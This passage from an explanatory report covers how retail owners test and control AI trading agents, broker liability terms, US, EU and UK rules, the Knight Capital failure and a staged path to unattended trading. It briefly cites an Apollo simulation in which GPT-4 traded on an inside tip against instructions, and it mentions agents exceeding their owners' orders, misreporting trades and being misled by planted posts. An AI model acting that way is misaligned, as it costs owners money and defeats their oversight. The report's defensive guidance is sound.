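The agent's other tools need the same check, because a real mailbox or payment card still works while the agent trades on a mock broker. The owner should disconnect these tools during the test or replace them with mock versions. If the agent can run programs, its code sandbox should allow connections only to the services the test needs.

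### The case for small real stakes

Some people conclude that only trading with real money can answer the question. Nof1 calls paper trading a useful baseline but argues that it cannot reproduce the execution problems, adverse selection and accountability of a real market. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) takes a similar view of an earlier simulation. The simulation had helped the team design its system, but the team did not count it as evidence of reliable trading, because the simulation's currency was worth nothing.

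A shared market also shows what happens when many agents buy the same asset, which a private paper account can't. In that project's real-money phase, more than 3,000 agents traded a dozen crypto tokens. Barton and colleagues report that 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour. On private paper accounts, each agent would have bought at the quoted price, and its order would not have changed the price for the others.

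Accountability is a weaker argument because a model has no savings. Real money can change its behaviour only through what it reads, and an owner can give it the same text with a mock account. Owners, however, may watch a real account more closely or interfere after a loss, and neither behaviour will show up in a mock test.

Testing with real money can be expensive. The median account in the 3,000-agent project lost about half of its money and only 16% made a profit, though the market was unusually harsh, with a 2.3% fee on every swap. Alpha Arena's stock contests used 32 accounts of $10,000 each, so a loss of a third comes to more than $100,000. Such sums buy knowledge but also publicity, which a retail customer doesn't need.

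An owner can learn much of this for far less money by placing small live orders. With FinAgent Orchestration's default cap of $25 per order, a hundred orders total at most $2,500. If slippage and spreads cost 0.2%, the experiment costs about $5, not counting gains or losses from the agent's choices.

It makes sense to run the paper account alongside the live one and send every decision to both, so the owner can compare the fills directly. If the mock fills a buy order at $10.00 and the live broker fills it at $10.02, the owner can see the 0.2% difference without waiting for a profit or loss.

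Small orders can't show what large ones will cost. A $25 order would buy two and a half shares in the earlier example, where 300 were on offer at the quoted price. It would fill at that price in the live test, just as in the mock, but the 5,000-share order would still cost $1,585 more than either test had suggested. An owner who plans to trade that much can look up how many shares are on offer at each price and calculate the cost in advance.

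## Who is responsible when an agent's order loses money?

Suppose an agent does well with small live orders, its owner adds money, and it then buys 1,000 shares when the owner asked for ten. If the trade loses money, the owner is left with the loss unless they can make the broker or the AI company pay. Brokers argue that the owner bears the loss because they authorised the agent. Some members of Congress worry that the makers of trading agents do a regulated job without being bound by the duties that come with it. Regulators mostly reply that brokers' existing duties still apply.

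### What the customer agrees to

Robinhood tells customers that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades, and Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. At the launch in May, Robinhood added that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents that customers connect. tastytrade makes customers responsible for how they set up its server and for every order from the account. It also disclaims responsibility if using an AI system leads to unauthorised access to account data. Interactive Brokers makes the customer responsible for checking each draft.

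The brokers reasonably argue that the customer is responsible, because the customer picked the model, wrote the request and decided whether to approve each trade, while the broker saw only a valid order for 1,000 shares. If brokers had to refund every order that a customer later called a mistake, customers could keep the trades that made money and get refunds for the rest.

Robinhood also told Roberts that using an agent is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison works for advice, but a broker would normally want a signed authorisation before letting a friend place trades in a customer's account.

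A contract cannot waive compliance with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so a customer who "assumes all risk" has not excused a broker that breaks the Act. However, many of the rules that bind brokers give customers no direct right to sue, and most disputes between brokers and customers go to arbitration.

Robinhood wrote a version of its *AI Agent Agreement* for employees testing its built-in agents, separate from the public customer agreement. Testers accept that the agent's output is not a recommendation, and they take responsibility for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it. Robinhood excludes liability for indirect damages, including investment losses. Unless the ordinary customer agreement provides another remedy, a tester can only stop using the agent. The agreement also allows for an agentic account with margin, in which a tester could lose more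 than the deposit. Robinhood may have softened some of these terms for the public.

### Is anyone giving investment advice?

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is broadly anyone whose business is advising others about securities for pay. An adviser has a fiduciary duty to put clients' interests first and disclose conflicts of interest.

When a customer asks a paid chatbot which stock to buy, its answer is very like advice. The company selling the subscription would reply that its business is general-purpose software, which also writes poems and computer code. The law exempts publishers that give all their readers the same advice, but an agent that reads a customer's holdings before answering tailors its advice to that customer. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, adds that even if the agent gives advice, the adviser could be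 its developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. The lawyers think the SEC may settle this case by case, with years of litigation.

Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has separately required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a trade or strategy. The duty does not arise if the broker recommends nothing, so a broker can argue that any recommendation came from the customer's own agent.

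That argument is strong when the customer connects Claude from outside. It is weaker for Robinhood's built-in agents, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, supplies the tools and puts its name on the product. Robinhood also runs a managed portfolio service, Robinhood Strategies, through a registered investment adviser. It can point out that the firm manages the portfolio in Strategies, whereas an agent's owner sets the agent's strategy. That distinction is clear when the owner types "buy $200 of Ford stock" but hard to see when the owner asks the agent to find good trades overnight.

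State regulators have challenged Robinhood's description of its business before. Massachusetts accused the company in 2020 of using gamelike features to push inexperienced customers to trade, and later argued that this broke a state fiduciary rule. Robinhood settled these claims, along with others over a data breach, for $7.5 million in January 2024, so no court decided whether the app's prompts amounted to advice.

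### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins that AI firms had so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework" while their systems made or enabled investment decisions for retail investors. They asked him to answer 13 questions by 31 July.

Several questions concern responsibility. The members asked when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, what liability it bears, and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duty. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended order limits, transaction logs or a process for customer disputes. Another question was whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on prompt injections or social media rumours. (The letter carries seven signatures, although Office of Rep. Bill Foster's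 *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) names an eighth member, Brittany Pettersen.)

The members urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. By 13 August, two weeks after the deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on a personal blog (elmerdata.ai, 2026), had found no public reply. The silence may mean little, as the post notes, because the members belong to the minority party and cannot compel an answer, and agencies often reply to such letters late, privately or never.

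A related question is whether an app that prepares trades must register as a broker. According to Baker Botts' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration*, SEC staff said in an April statement that some apps that prepare transactions in crypto securities need not register. The statement covers apps that turn terms the user has chosen into commands for the user's own wallet to sign. An agent that chooses the investment and the amount itself does not fit that description.

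If every company whose chatbot discusses stocks had to register as an adviser, some would probably block the subject, and customers would lose help with ordinary questions such as how a bond fund works. A narrower rule could apply adviser duties only to companies that market an agent for choosing and placing trades. That would leave a large gap, because the rule would mostly not cover general-purpose models that customers connect to their accounts themselves.

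### The controls a broker must keep in its own hands

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) already requires some protection against bad orders. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or similar trading venue, or that give customers access through their own connection. The broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate.

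The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. A broker cannot satisfy the rule with a cap in a customer's settings file or with an AI company's automated check.

The controls are better at catching orders the account can't pay for than smaller mistakes. If an agent with $5,000 orders 1,000 shares at $80, the broker should reject the $80,000 order. If the agent orders 50 shares when its owner asked for five, the account can pay the $4,000, and the order looks ordinary to a large broker. If the agent accidentally repeats a $200 order a minute later, that also looks ordinary, since people often buy in instalments.

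When a retail broker sends its orders to a market maker, the market maker may be the firm connected to the exchange. The rule does not cover crypto assets that are not securities, although Robinhood lets agents trade crypto. The SEC can fine a broker that breaks the rule, but the rule itself does not entitle customers to a refund. A customer could still cite the violation in arbitration as evidence of negligence.

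The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, says that brokers' duties have not changed. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes its rules as technologically neutral and points firms to Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. It warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give, or take so many steps that outcomes are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict agents' actions and where to involve a person.

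These are suggestions, and FINRA wrote them for firms that use AI in their own business. They do not settle what a broker owes a customer who uses an agent from outside the firm. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by FINRA executive Ruppert, does not settle this either. It lists trade execution agents among the types that member firms are beginning to explore, and states that it neither creates new requirements nor relieves firms of existing ones.

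In a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He was speaking for himself and not for the Commission. This principle would make the disclaimers hard to defend for Robinhood's built-in agents, because Robinhood plainly deployed those agents. It is harder to apply when the customer connects an outside agent. As elmerdata.ai points out, the broker then provides the account, the developer provides the model and the customer connects the two, so it is unclear who deployed the tool.

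The broker must still watch for manipulation, no matter who deployed the agent. FINRA reports that criminals have begun to take over brokerage accounts, sell the customers' investments and buy shares of small companies whose price they want to push up. An agent misled by a planted post could make much the same trades. A broker that looks for sudden switches from large funds into one obscure stock could catch both kinds of trading.

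### Payments have better protection than trades

In the US, a federal rule called Regulation E limits how much a consumer can lose to unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers from bank accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50, but a later report can raise that to $500. A customer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of its appearing on a statement may have to bear everything the thief takes after that. A separate law limits the loss on a credit card to $50.

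The limits do not apply to payments the customer authorised. Under Regulation E, if a consumer gives someone their card or password, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The drafters had people in mind, but a bank could argue that the rule also covers an agent. A customer who gave an agent a bank login would probably bear the loss if it paid the wrong bill. The customer should notify the bank as well as disconnect the agent, because the agent's authority ends only with that notice.

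An Alabama court considered a similar problem with a human agent in 1978. A man lent his American Express card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the charges were not unauthorised because the man had handed over the card voluntarily, so the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised charges did not protect him. Telling an AI agent to spend no more than $500 has the same weakness. If the card issuer enforces the limit, it can decline charges that exceed it.

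Regulation E also excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so its limits do not apply to a bad trade. State law offers some protection instead. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in some form, a broker that transfers a customer's securities on the order of someone without authority must generally restore them. The different rules lead to these results:

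| What happened | Payment | Securities trade |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen credential | Federal limits apply, starting at $50 | The broker must generally restore the securities |
| The agent misreads the owner's request | The owner probably pays | The owner pays under the broker's terms |
| A stranger's hidden text misleads the agent | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the broker's terms put the loss on the owner |

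The case in the last row is unsettled because the stranger had no authority but also never held the credential. The order came from an agent that the owner had connected on purpose. Robinhood and tastytrade both belong to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which covers cash and securities that go missing when a broker fails but does not repay trading losses.

### When the agent's order breaks the law

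An agent could also expose its owner to a penalty, for example for spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it fills, usually to mislead other traders. LexBlog asks who has that intent when an agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic. In December 2024, staff of the US futures regulator issued guidance confirming that existing requirements apply to AI, but they did not answer this question.

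In cases involving simpler programs, courts have examined what the people behind them knew or intended. Michael Coscia, a futures trader convicted of spoofing in 2015, used software to place his orders, and its programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. In another case, a fault at the crypto exchange Quoine let a customer's program sell at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the program and ruled against Quoine.

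A language model does not fit this approach well, because it may make a trade that neither its developer nor its owner foresaw. In Apollo's simulation, GPT-4 traded on an inside tip after a colleague had said that management would not approve. An owner in that position could show that they had forbidden the trade, which would help against a charge of fraud. That evidence would help less if they had also told the agent to make money by any means and never checked what it did.

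### Britain, the EU and Australia

Regulators elsewhere have also mostly relied on existing rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, so a customer whose broker recommended nothing has a broader argument in Britain than in the US. The EU's markets regulator said in 2024 that investment firms using AI must still act in their clients' best interests and that their management remains responsible. Australia's securities regulator reminded licensed firms the same year that their existing obligations apply to AI.

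These statements mainly concern AI that the firm itself uses, so they have the same gap as FINRA's report. The EU has also revised its product liability law to cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A customer can't use this law to claim for a trading loss on its own from the maker of a faulty agent, because the law compensates for injury, damaged property and destroyed data.

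For payments, a customer's loss is normally capped at £35 in Britain and €50 in the EU, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Under Australia's ePayments Code, which banks join voluntarily, customers can be liable for losses they caused by sharing a passcode. A customer who gives an agent a banking password may therefore lose protection in all three places.

### Who has a reason to prevent the error

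A company that has to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them. Suppose a broker has 200,000 customers who use agents, and each year one in 1,000 of them loses $400 to an accidentally repeated order, for a total of $80,000. The broker could prevent these losses with software that costs $200,000. If it had to refund the losses, the software would pay for itself in two and a half years. If the customers bear them, the broker saves nothing by building the software, and each customer's expected loss of 40 cents a year is too small for any of them to pay for it alone.

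In disputes over cash machine withdrawals, for example, US banks for many years had to refund the customer unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could often leave the customer to prove the fraud. The security engineer Ross Anderson observed that US banks suffered less fraud, even though they may have spent less on security, and thought British banks had grown careless because their customers bore the losses.

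Brokers have other reasons to build limits. Webull added its confirmation screen, and Interactive Brokers restricted its partition, although both could have relied on disclaimers. A well-publicised loss can drive customers away, and regulators may ask questions. But concern for reputation gives brokers less reason to prevent small losses, such as $400 lost to a repeated order, because these will not make the news.

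If the broker had to pay for every loss, a customer could tell an agent to gamble on options, keep the winnings and blame the agent for the losses. It makes more sense to assign responsibility for each kind of error to whoever can most easily prevent it. The broker can most easily stop repeated orders and orders that arrive after the customer has revoked access. The AI company can train a model to ignore strangers' instructions and to report its trades honestly. The customer decides how much money to risk and on what strategy, and should bear the ordinary losses from those choices.

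This division requires evidence of what went wrong. With an outside agent, the broker has the order and the AI company has the conversation, so the customer must gather both to show that a request for ten shares became an order for 1,000. Under the employee-testing agreement for the built-in agents, Robinhood logs the prompts, output and actions together. If it also does this for the public version, it could establish the cause of most errors itself, which makes it more reasonable to ask it to pay for the ones it could have prevented.

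### Losses that no customer agreed to

Customers can accept the risk of their own agent's trades, but not on behalf of other people. Suppose 2,000 agents read the same report and each sells $400 of a thinly traded stock. Their combined sales of $800,000 push the price down 10%. That day, a woman who has never used an agent or signed any of the brokers' terms has to sell shares that were worth $20,000 before the drop, and she gets $2,000 less for them. Every order was small and legal, and each agent's owner contributed only about $1 to her loss, so she has nobody worth suing.

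Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had studied the herding that could happen if agents learned from similar data or responded alike to the same signals. In his May speech, Atkins also warned that errors could spread at an alarming speed if many firms adopt the same tools. elmerdata.ai cites two earlier cases of herding by automated strategies: portfolio insurance, a method of selling as prices fall, which worsened the 1987 crash, and the quantitative funds that sold similar holdings together in August 2007.

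The most direct evidence for herding among language-model agents is the project in which 1,544 agents bought the same crypto token within an hour. But those agents had only a dozen tokens to choose from, while a stock trader has thousands of choices. In the simulated market where a few hundred agents crashed a stock, every agent was given the same model and headline. Robinhood's built-in agents are closer to that setup than outside agents are, because the version Roberts saw demonstrated offered only three models. If most customers choose the free one, many agents will reason alike.

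There is also evidence that agents differ. The models in the hoax tests disagreed about some of the same false stories, and repeated runs of one model earned different returns. Owners also hold different stocks and run their agents at different hours. For now, the danger is mainly to small stocks, because agents trade with too little money to move the whole market.

Limits on individual accounts do little to prevent this herding, since every agent in the example could be well under its cap. A broker can see orders from all its own customers and could slow agents down when too many of them trade the same small stock at once. That would make some customers wait, and the last to trade would get worse prices if the news were true. Regulators could also require brokers to mark orders that come from AI agents, which would at least show how often herding happens. EU rules already require investment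 firms to identify their own trading algorithms when they report trades.

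## How much testing is enough before an agent gets real funds?

EU investment firms also have to test their trading algorithms before using them. Most of the brokers described above let a retail customer give an agent access to a funded account without a trial period.

### What brokers and regulators require

Interactive Brokers is the exception because it requires customers to approve at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks before they can turn on Autonomous Trading. Inskip adds that each trade must be for $100 or more, so a customer can qualify with about $1,000 of orders. Customers on the firm's Lite plan cannot qualify, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. These rules may change, since the firm warned at the October launch that its limits could evolve.

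The published rule counts only trades the customer submits, with no mention of rejected drafts, and customers may edit a draft before sending it. A customer who deleted 30 bad drafts and corrected ten others before submitting them would apparently qualify. Interactive Brokers also plans to let customers take an eligibility test instead. It has not described the test, but a test for customers would presumably measure their own knowledge rather than their agents' performance.

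Inskip describes no similar trial at the other six brokers. Until October, TradeStation required a $10,000 balance and a paid AI subscription, but neither was evidence that the agent worked. tastytrade recommends rehearsing on the mock broker but doesn't require it.

Professional firms in the EU face far more detailed rules under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms and trading venues. The European Commission's RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* of 19 July 2016) requires firms that use trading algorithms to test that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working when markets are under stress. Firms must run these tests in an environment separate from the one where they trade.

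Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch. Before the launch, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. The European Commission wanted these initial limits to be cautious and firms to watch a new algorithm more closely than usual. Once the algorithm is running, the firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. They must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

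RTS 6 sets no minimum number of clean test orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority expects firms with highly complex algorithms to test more than firms with simple ones (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

These duties fall on investment firms, so they don't apply to a customer who connects Claude, but it is less clear whether they apply to the customer's broker. ESMA considers trading algorithmic whenever software decides a detail such as the timing or quantity of an order, even if a person then approves it. When one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA also holds the executing firm responsible. But its guidance is not binding, and its example involves two firms rather than a retail customer with a chatbot. The question could soon matter, because Interactive Brokers plans to offer Autonomous Trading through its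 Irish company.

### What ten clean trades prove

An agent could complete the ten trades with no errors and no corrections by the customer just by luck. If it gets a fraction *p* of its orders wrong, and the orders are independent, the chance of *n* clean orders in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that gets one order in ten wrong would therefore have a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of passing.

The same formula shows which error rates a clean run rules out. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

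| Clean orders in a row | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at ten orders every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20 weeks |
| 299 | just under 1% | 60 weeks |

After ten trades without an error, the agent might still get a quarter of its orders wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1% takes 299 orders with no errors, or 473 with one error.

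Whether a bound of 26% is tolerable depends on how much an error costs. Suppose an agent places 250 orders a year and each bad order loses 5% of its value. At a 26% error rate, its 65 bad orders would lose about $80 in total if each were for $25, and about $3,250 if each were for $1,000. At a 1% error rate, the $1,000 orders would lose about $125 a year. An owner who has tested very little should therefore compensate with a very low cap on order size.

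### Why the true error rate may be higher

The calculation assumes that the test orders are a fair sample of the orders the agent will place later. Ten trades in two weeks are rarely a fair sample. If an agent buys the same fund over and over, its clean record is little evidence of how it would handle a stock split or a trading halt. Suppose an owner runs 299 test orders by repeating 30 different requests about ten times each. If the agent handles a given request the same way every time, the owner has tested only 30 cases, and the bound is 9.5%.

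A short trial also tends to miss bad markets. If the market falls sharply on one day in 100, and those days occur at random, a trial of ten trading days has a 90% chance of missing them all. The agent might then trade through a sharp fall for the first time when nobody is approving its orders.

The bound also does not cover attacks. An attacker could plant a story that fools the agent every time, and the owner's test orders would not include such a story unless the owner wrote one.

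Even a good record may come from a model that the customer no longer uses. Inskip's USO options spread example used Claude Opus 5, and the options expired in August. By 2 November, her guide listed Opus 5.5 among the models likely to be most capable. The newer model may well be better, but ten clean trades by the older one are not evidence that it is.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A firm can also test most of a system and miss the part that fails. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million after a technician did not copy new code to one of its servers.

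Knight wrote new code for the router that sent its orders to the market, to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders due to start on 1 August 2012. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

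Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was gone. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion in unintended short positions.

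Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop trading. Staff had to watch a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, raised no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

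A retail agent with $500 in cash cannot do damage on this scale, but its owner could make several of the same mistakes. Testing only Knight's seven good servers would have found no errors, however many orders were sent. A customer's tests may likewise miss part of the setup, such as a scheduled job that still uses last month's instructions or a second computer with a higher order cap.

The missing comparison is just as useful for one small purchase. If the owner asks for $200 of a stock, software outside the agent can add up the fills and block further buying once they reach $200. That would stop a repeated order even if the agent had lost track of the first one.

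Knight's attempted fix shows the risk of undoing the latest change before anyone knows what caused the problem. For example, if a false price feed led to a bad trade and the owner responded by going back to an older model, that model would trade on the same false prices.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, after a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. An owner who finds that an agent has placed a duplicate order should check every way the agent can place orders, not only the one that failed.

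The fault in Knight's system was repeatable, so a single test order through the eighth server, with the flag set, would probably have exposed it. But a language model may mishandle a request that it handled correctly before, so testing every part of the system once is not enough.

### Six stages from reading to trading alone

The path below combines recommendations and requirements from several sources, because none of the brokers or regulators above prescribes a complete path from the first connection to unattended trading. Inskip recommends starting with read-only access, tastytrade recommends using its mock broker before live trading, Interactive Brokers requires approved orders before unattended ones, and RTS 6 requires limits at launch. The order counts and waiting periods are unofficial suggestions for someone trading modest sums.

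| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only access | Read one account | 20 correct reports of holdings, cash and open orders over at least a week | An invented or missing holding: restart this stage |
| 2. Shadow mode | Read one account and propose orders, which software only records | 50 varied proposals that match the owner's requests | A proposal based on wrong holdings: stage 1 |
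| 3. Mock broker | Trade simulated money, with no live credential on the computer | 299 varied orders without a serious error | A serious error: find the cause and restart the count |
| 4. Small live orders | Draft orders of about $100, which the owner submits one by one | 30 drafts over at least a month that needed no correction | A serious error in a draft: stage 3 |
| 5. Unattended trading | Trade alone in a dedicated agent account with $500 in cash, an order cap and a daily limit | Three months without an unexplained order, and one successful practice stop | An unexplained order or a new model: stage 3 |
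| 6. Higher limits | Trade alone with limits no more than double the previous ones | Three more months before each further increase | A loss limit reached: previous limits. A serious error: stage 3 |

The owner should decide what counts as a serious error before the test starts. A reasonable list would include trading the wrong stock or the wrong amount, buying instead of selling, repeating an order, placing an order that nobody requested, and falsely reporting what the agent did. Whether a trade makes or loses money does not determine whether it was an error.

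The first test is whether the agent can read the account correctly, because every later decision depends on that. Inskip advises asking the agent for positions and balances and comparing its answers with the broker's app. The read-only credential used for this test is also enough for shadow mode, as long as the software only records proposals and doesn't ask the broker to check them. The owner should remove that credential before moving to the mock broker.

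Few people would check 299 orders by hand, but a short program can send the agent a list of requests and compare its orders with the right answers. The list should include partial fills, lost replies and planted stories, because an agent could too easily get a clean record without them.

Restarting the count is fair only if the owner has found and fixed the cause of the error. An agent that gets 1% of its orders wrong has a 5% chance of completing 299 clean orders on any one attempt. If the owner keeps retrying without fixing the cause, the chance that the agent passes within ten attempts is about 40%. The rule also fails many good agents, since one with a 0.5% error rate has only a 22% chance of passing on its first attempt.

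An account that will never hold more than $500 doesn't justify testing 299 orders. An owner could reasonably stop at 30 and rely on the small balance to limit losses. Testing all 299 becomes worthwhile at stage 6, when the limits rise and each error costs more.

Small live orders test what the mock broker leaves out, such as real fills. Interactive Brokers customers can count these orders towards the ten trades the broker requires. They should still complete all 30, because a month of drafts is more likely than two weeks of drafts to include some bad news. The owner also has to log drafts that needed correcting, because the broker's list of completed trades will not show those corrections.

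Even three months of unattended trading may not include a sharp fall in the market. If there isn't one, the owner can wait longer or simulate one on a mock broker before raising the limits.

### When the model or its instructions change

RTS 6 requires testing after a material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter how an algorithm behaves or how much risk it takes. ESMA's examples include trading new kinds of instruments, replacing an outside provider or data feed, changing risk limits and retraining a machine-learning component. Most of these have retail equivalents, such as a customer allowing options for the first time, connecting a news service, raising the order cap or switching from one Claude model to another.

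ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. An owner who adds a sentence to the agent's instructions every week could have a very different agent by the end of the year, even though no single edit seemed to need a test.

Repeating the whole path after every edit would be impractical. Instead, the owner can save 100 of the mock-broker requests with their correct orders and run them again after each change. If all 100 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. The owner should also add new requests from time to time, since instructions adjusted to pass the same 100 may do worse on others. A new model should go through the full third stage before it trades alone. Until then, it can draft orders for approval.

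Interactive Brokers' published requirements do not mention qualifying again after a customer switches models, so customers have to impose this rule on themselves.

AI companies can also update a service without the customer doing anything, so it makes sense to run the saved requests every month as well. Macfarlanes, a law firm, notes that ESMA expects investment firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. A yearly check would be too infrequent for an agent whose model may change several times a year.

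RTS 6 requires firms to record when they made each material change, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A retail owner needs only a dated note of the model, the instructions and the limits. If the agent starts repeating orders in November, the owner can check the note to see what changed in October.

### Stopping the agent

RTS 6 requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA (2017) considers this essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. A retail customer may have to work through several screens to do the same, starting with disconnecting the agent.

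The customer should disconnect the agent at the broker, because closing the chat leaves its permission in place. At Interactive Brokers, this is done under Manage Third-Party Consents in Client Portal. The customer also has to close any other way the agent may have into the account, such as an API key in a settings file, a scheduled job or a browser that is still logged in. Access tokens at tastytrade last 15 minutes. Unless tastytrade confirms that revoking permission also cancels tokens already issued, its customers should check again for new orders after the last token expires.

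The customer next goes through the pending orders, which in a shared account requires first identifying the ones that came from the agent. In a dedicated agent account, the customer can go through all of them. Inskip reports that tastytrade's server tags each order it submits and that the agent cannot forge or switch off the tag.

An order can fill before a request to cancel it arrives. At tastytrade, an order marked "Live" is still open, while "Filled", "Cancelled", "Rejected" and "Expired" are final. The customer should keep checking until every order has a final status. If 40 shares of a 100-share order have already filled, cancelling stops the other 60 and leaves the customer with 40. The customer should also check for draft orders, since somebody might submit one by habit after the agent is no longer in use.

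Orders that protect a holding are an exception. If the agent has placed an order to sell a stock after a 15% fall, the customer should leave it in place until they have decided whether to keep the stock. In Interactive Brokers' partition, orders last only a day, so until then the customer will have to enter a new one each morning or accept the risk.

Disconnecting the agent and cancelling its orders leaves its positions open, so the customer still has to decide what to do with them. Options are the most urgent because they expire. One of Interactive Brokers' examples is an agent that sells weekly call options every Monday against lots of 100 shares. Suppose it holds 100 shares at $50 and has sold a call with a strike of $52.50. The customer disconnects the agent on Wednesday, and on Friday the stock closes at $60. The customer will have to sell the shares for $52.50 each, or $750 less in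 total than they are worth. The customer could have kept the shares by buying the call back earlier, but only if they knew about it.

For ordinary shares, a useful test is whether the customer would buy them today at the current price. If not, the customer can sell a heavily traded stock at once, but should use limit orders for a thinly traded one. RTS 6 similarly requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

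When software stops the agent, it can block new orders on its own and leave any sales to a person. Blocking new orders does little harm if the alarm is false. But if the software also sold everything automatically, a stop triggered by a false price feed would result in real sales.

### Matching the agent's records with the broker's

Before restarting anything, the owner needs to know what the agent did. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with the records of their brokers and trading venues, in real time where those records are supplied in real time. A retail owner can do a simpler check by comparing the agent's saved log with the broker's list of orders, fills, holdings and cash. At tastytrade, the agent's own order labels make the orders easier to match.

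Suppose the agent started with no shares, and its log shows two purchases of ten shares and a sale of five. The account should hold 15. If the broker shows 25, one purchase may have gone through twice. If the broker shows five, the agent may have counted a purchase that never filled.

An order that appears at the broker but not in the agent's log is the most serious mismatch. It could mean that the log is incomplete, that a second copy of the agent is running, or that someone has stolen the credentials. The owner should change the credentials and tell the broker before looking for a harmless explanation.

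The broker's records show more reliably what the account holds, but they do not show why the agent placed an order. The owner therefore also needs the agent's log, and should save it before deleting the conversation or reinstalling the software. The owner or a simple program, rather than the agent, should compare the log with the broker's records, because an agent that has misread its holdings once may misread them again. During unattended trading, this comparison should run every day. At Knight, one part of the system recorded that customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

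Only the owner should be able to restart the agent, much as RTS 6 requires a designated employee to re-enable a strategy that its controls have disabled. The owner should therefore check that no scheduled job will restart the agent.

All this is worth practising before the agent trades alone. While orders are still small, the owner can have the agent draft an order to buy one share at $40 when the stock trades at $80. The owner can then submit the order, disconnect the agent, check whether the order is still open, cancel it and compare the records. RTS 6 requires firms to test their arrangements for such disruptions every year.

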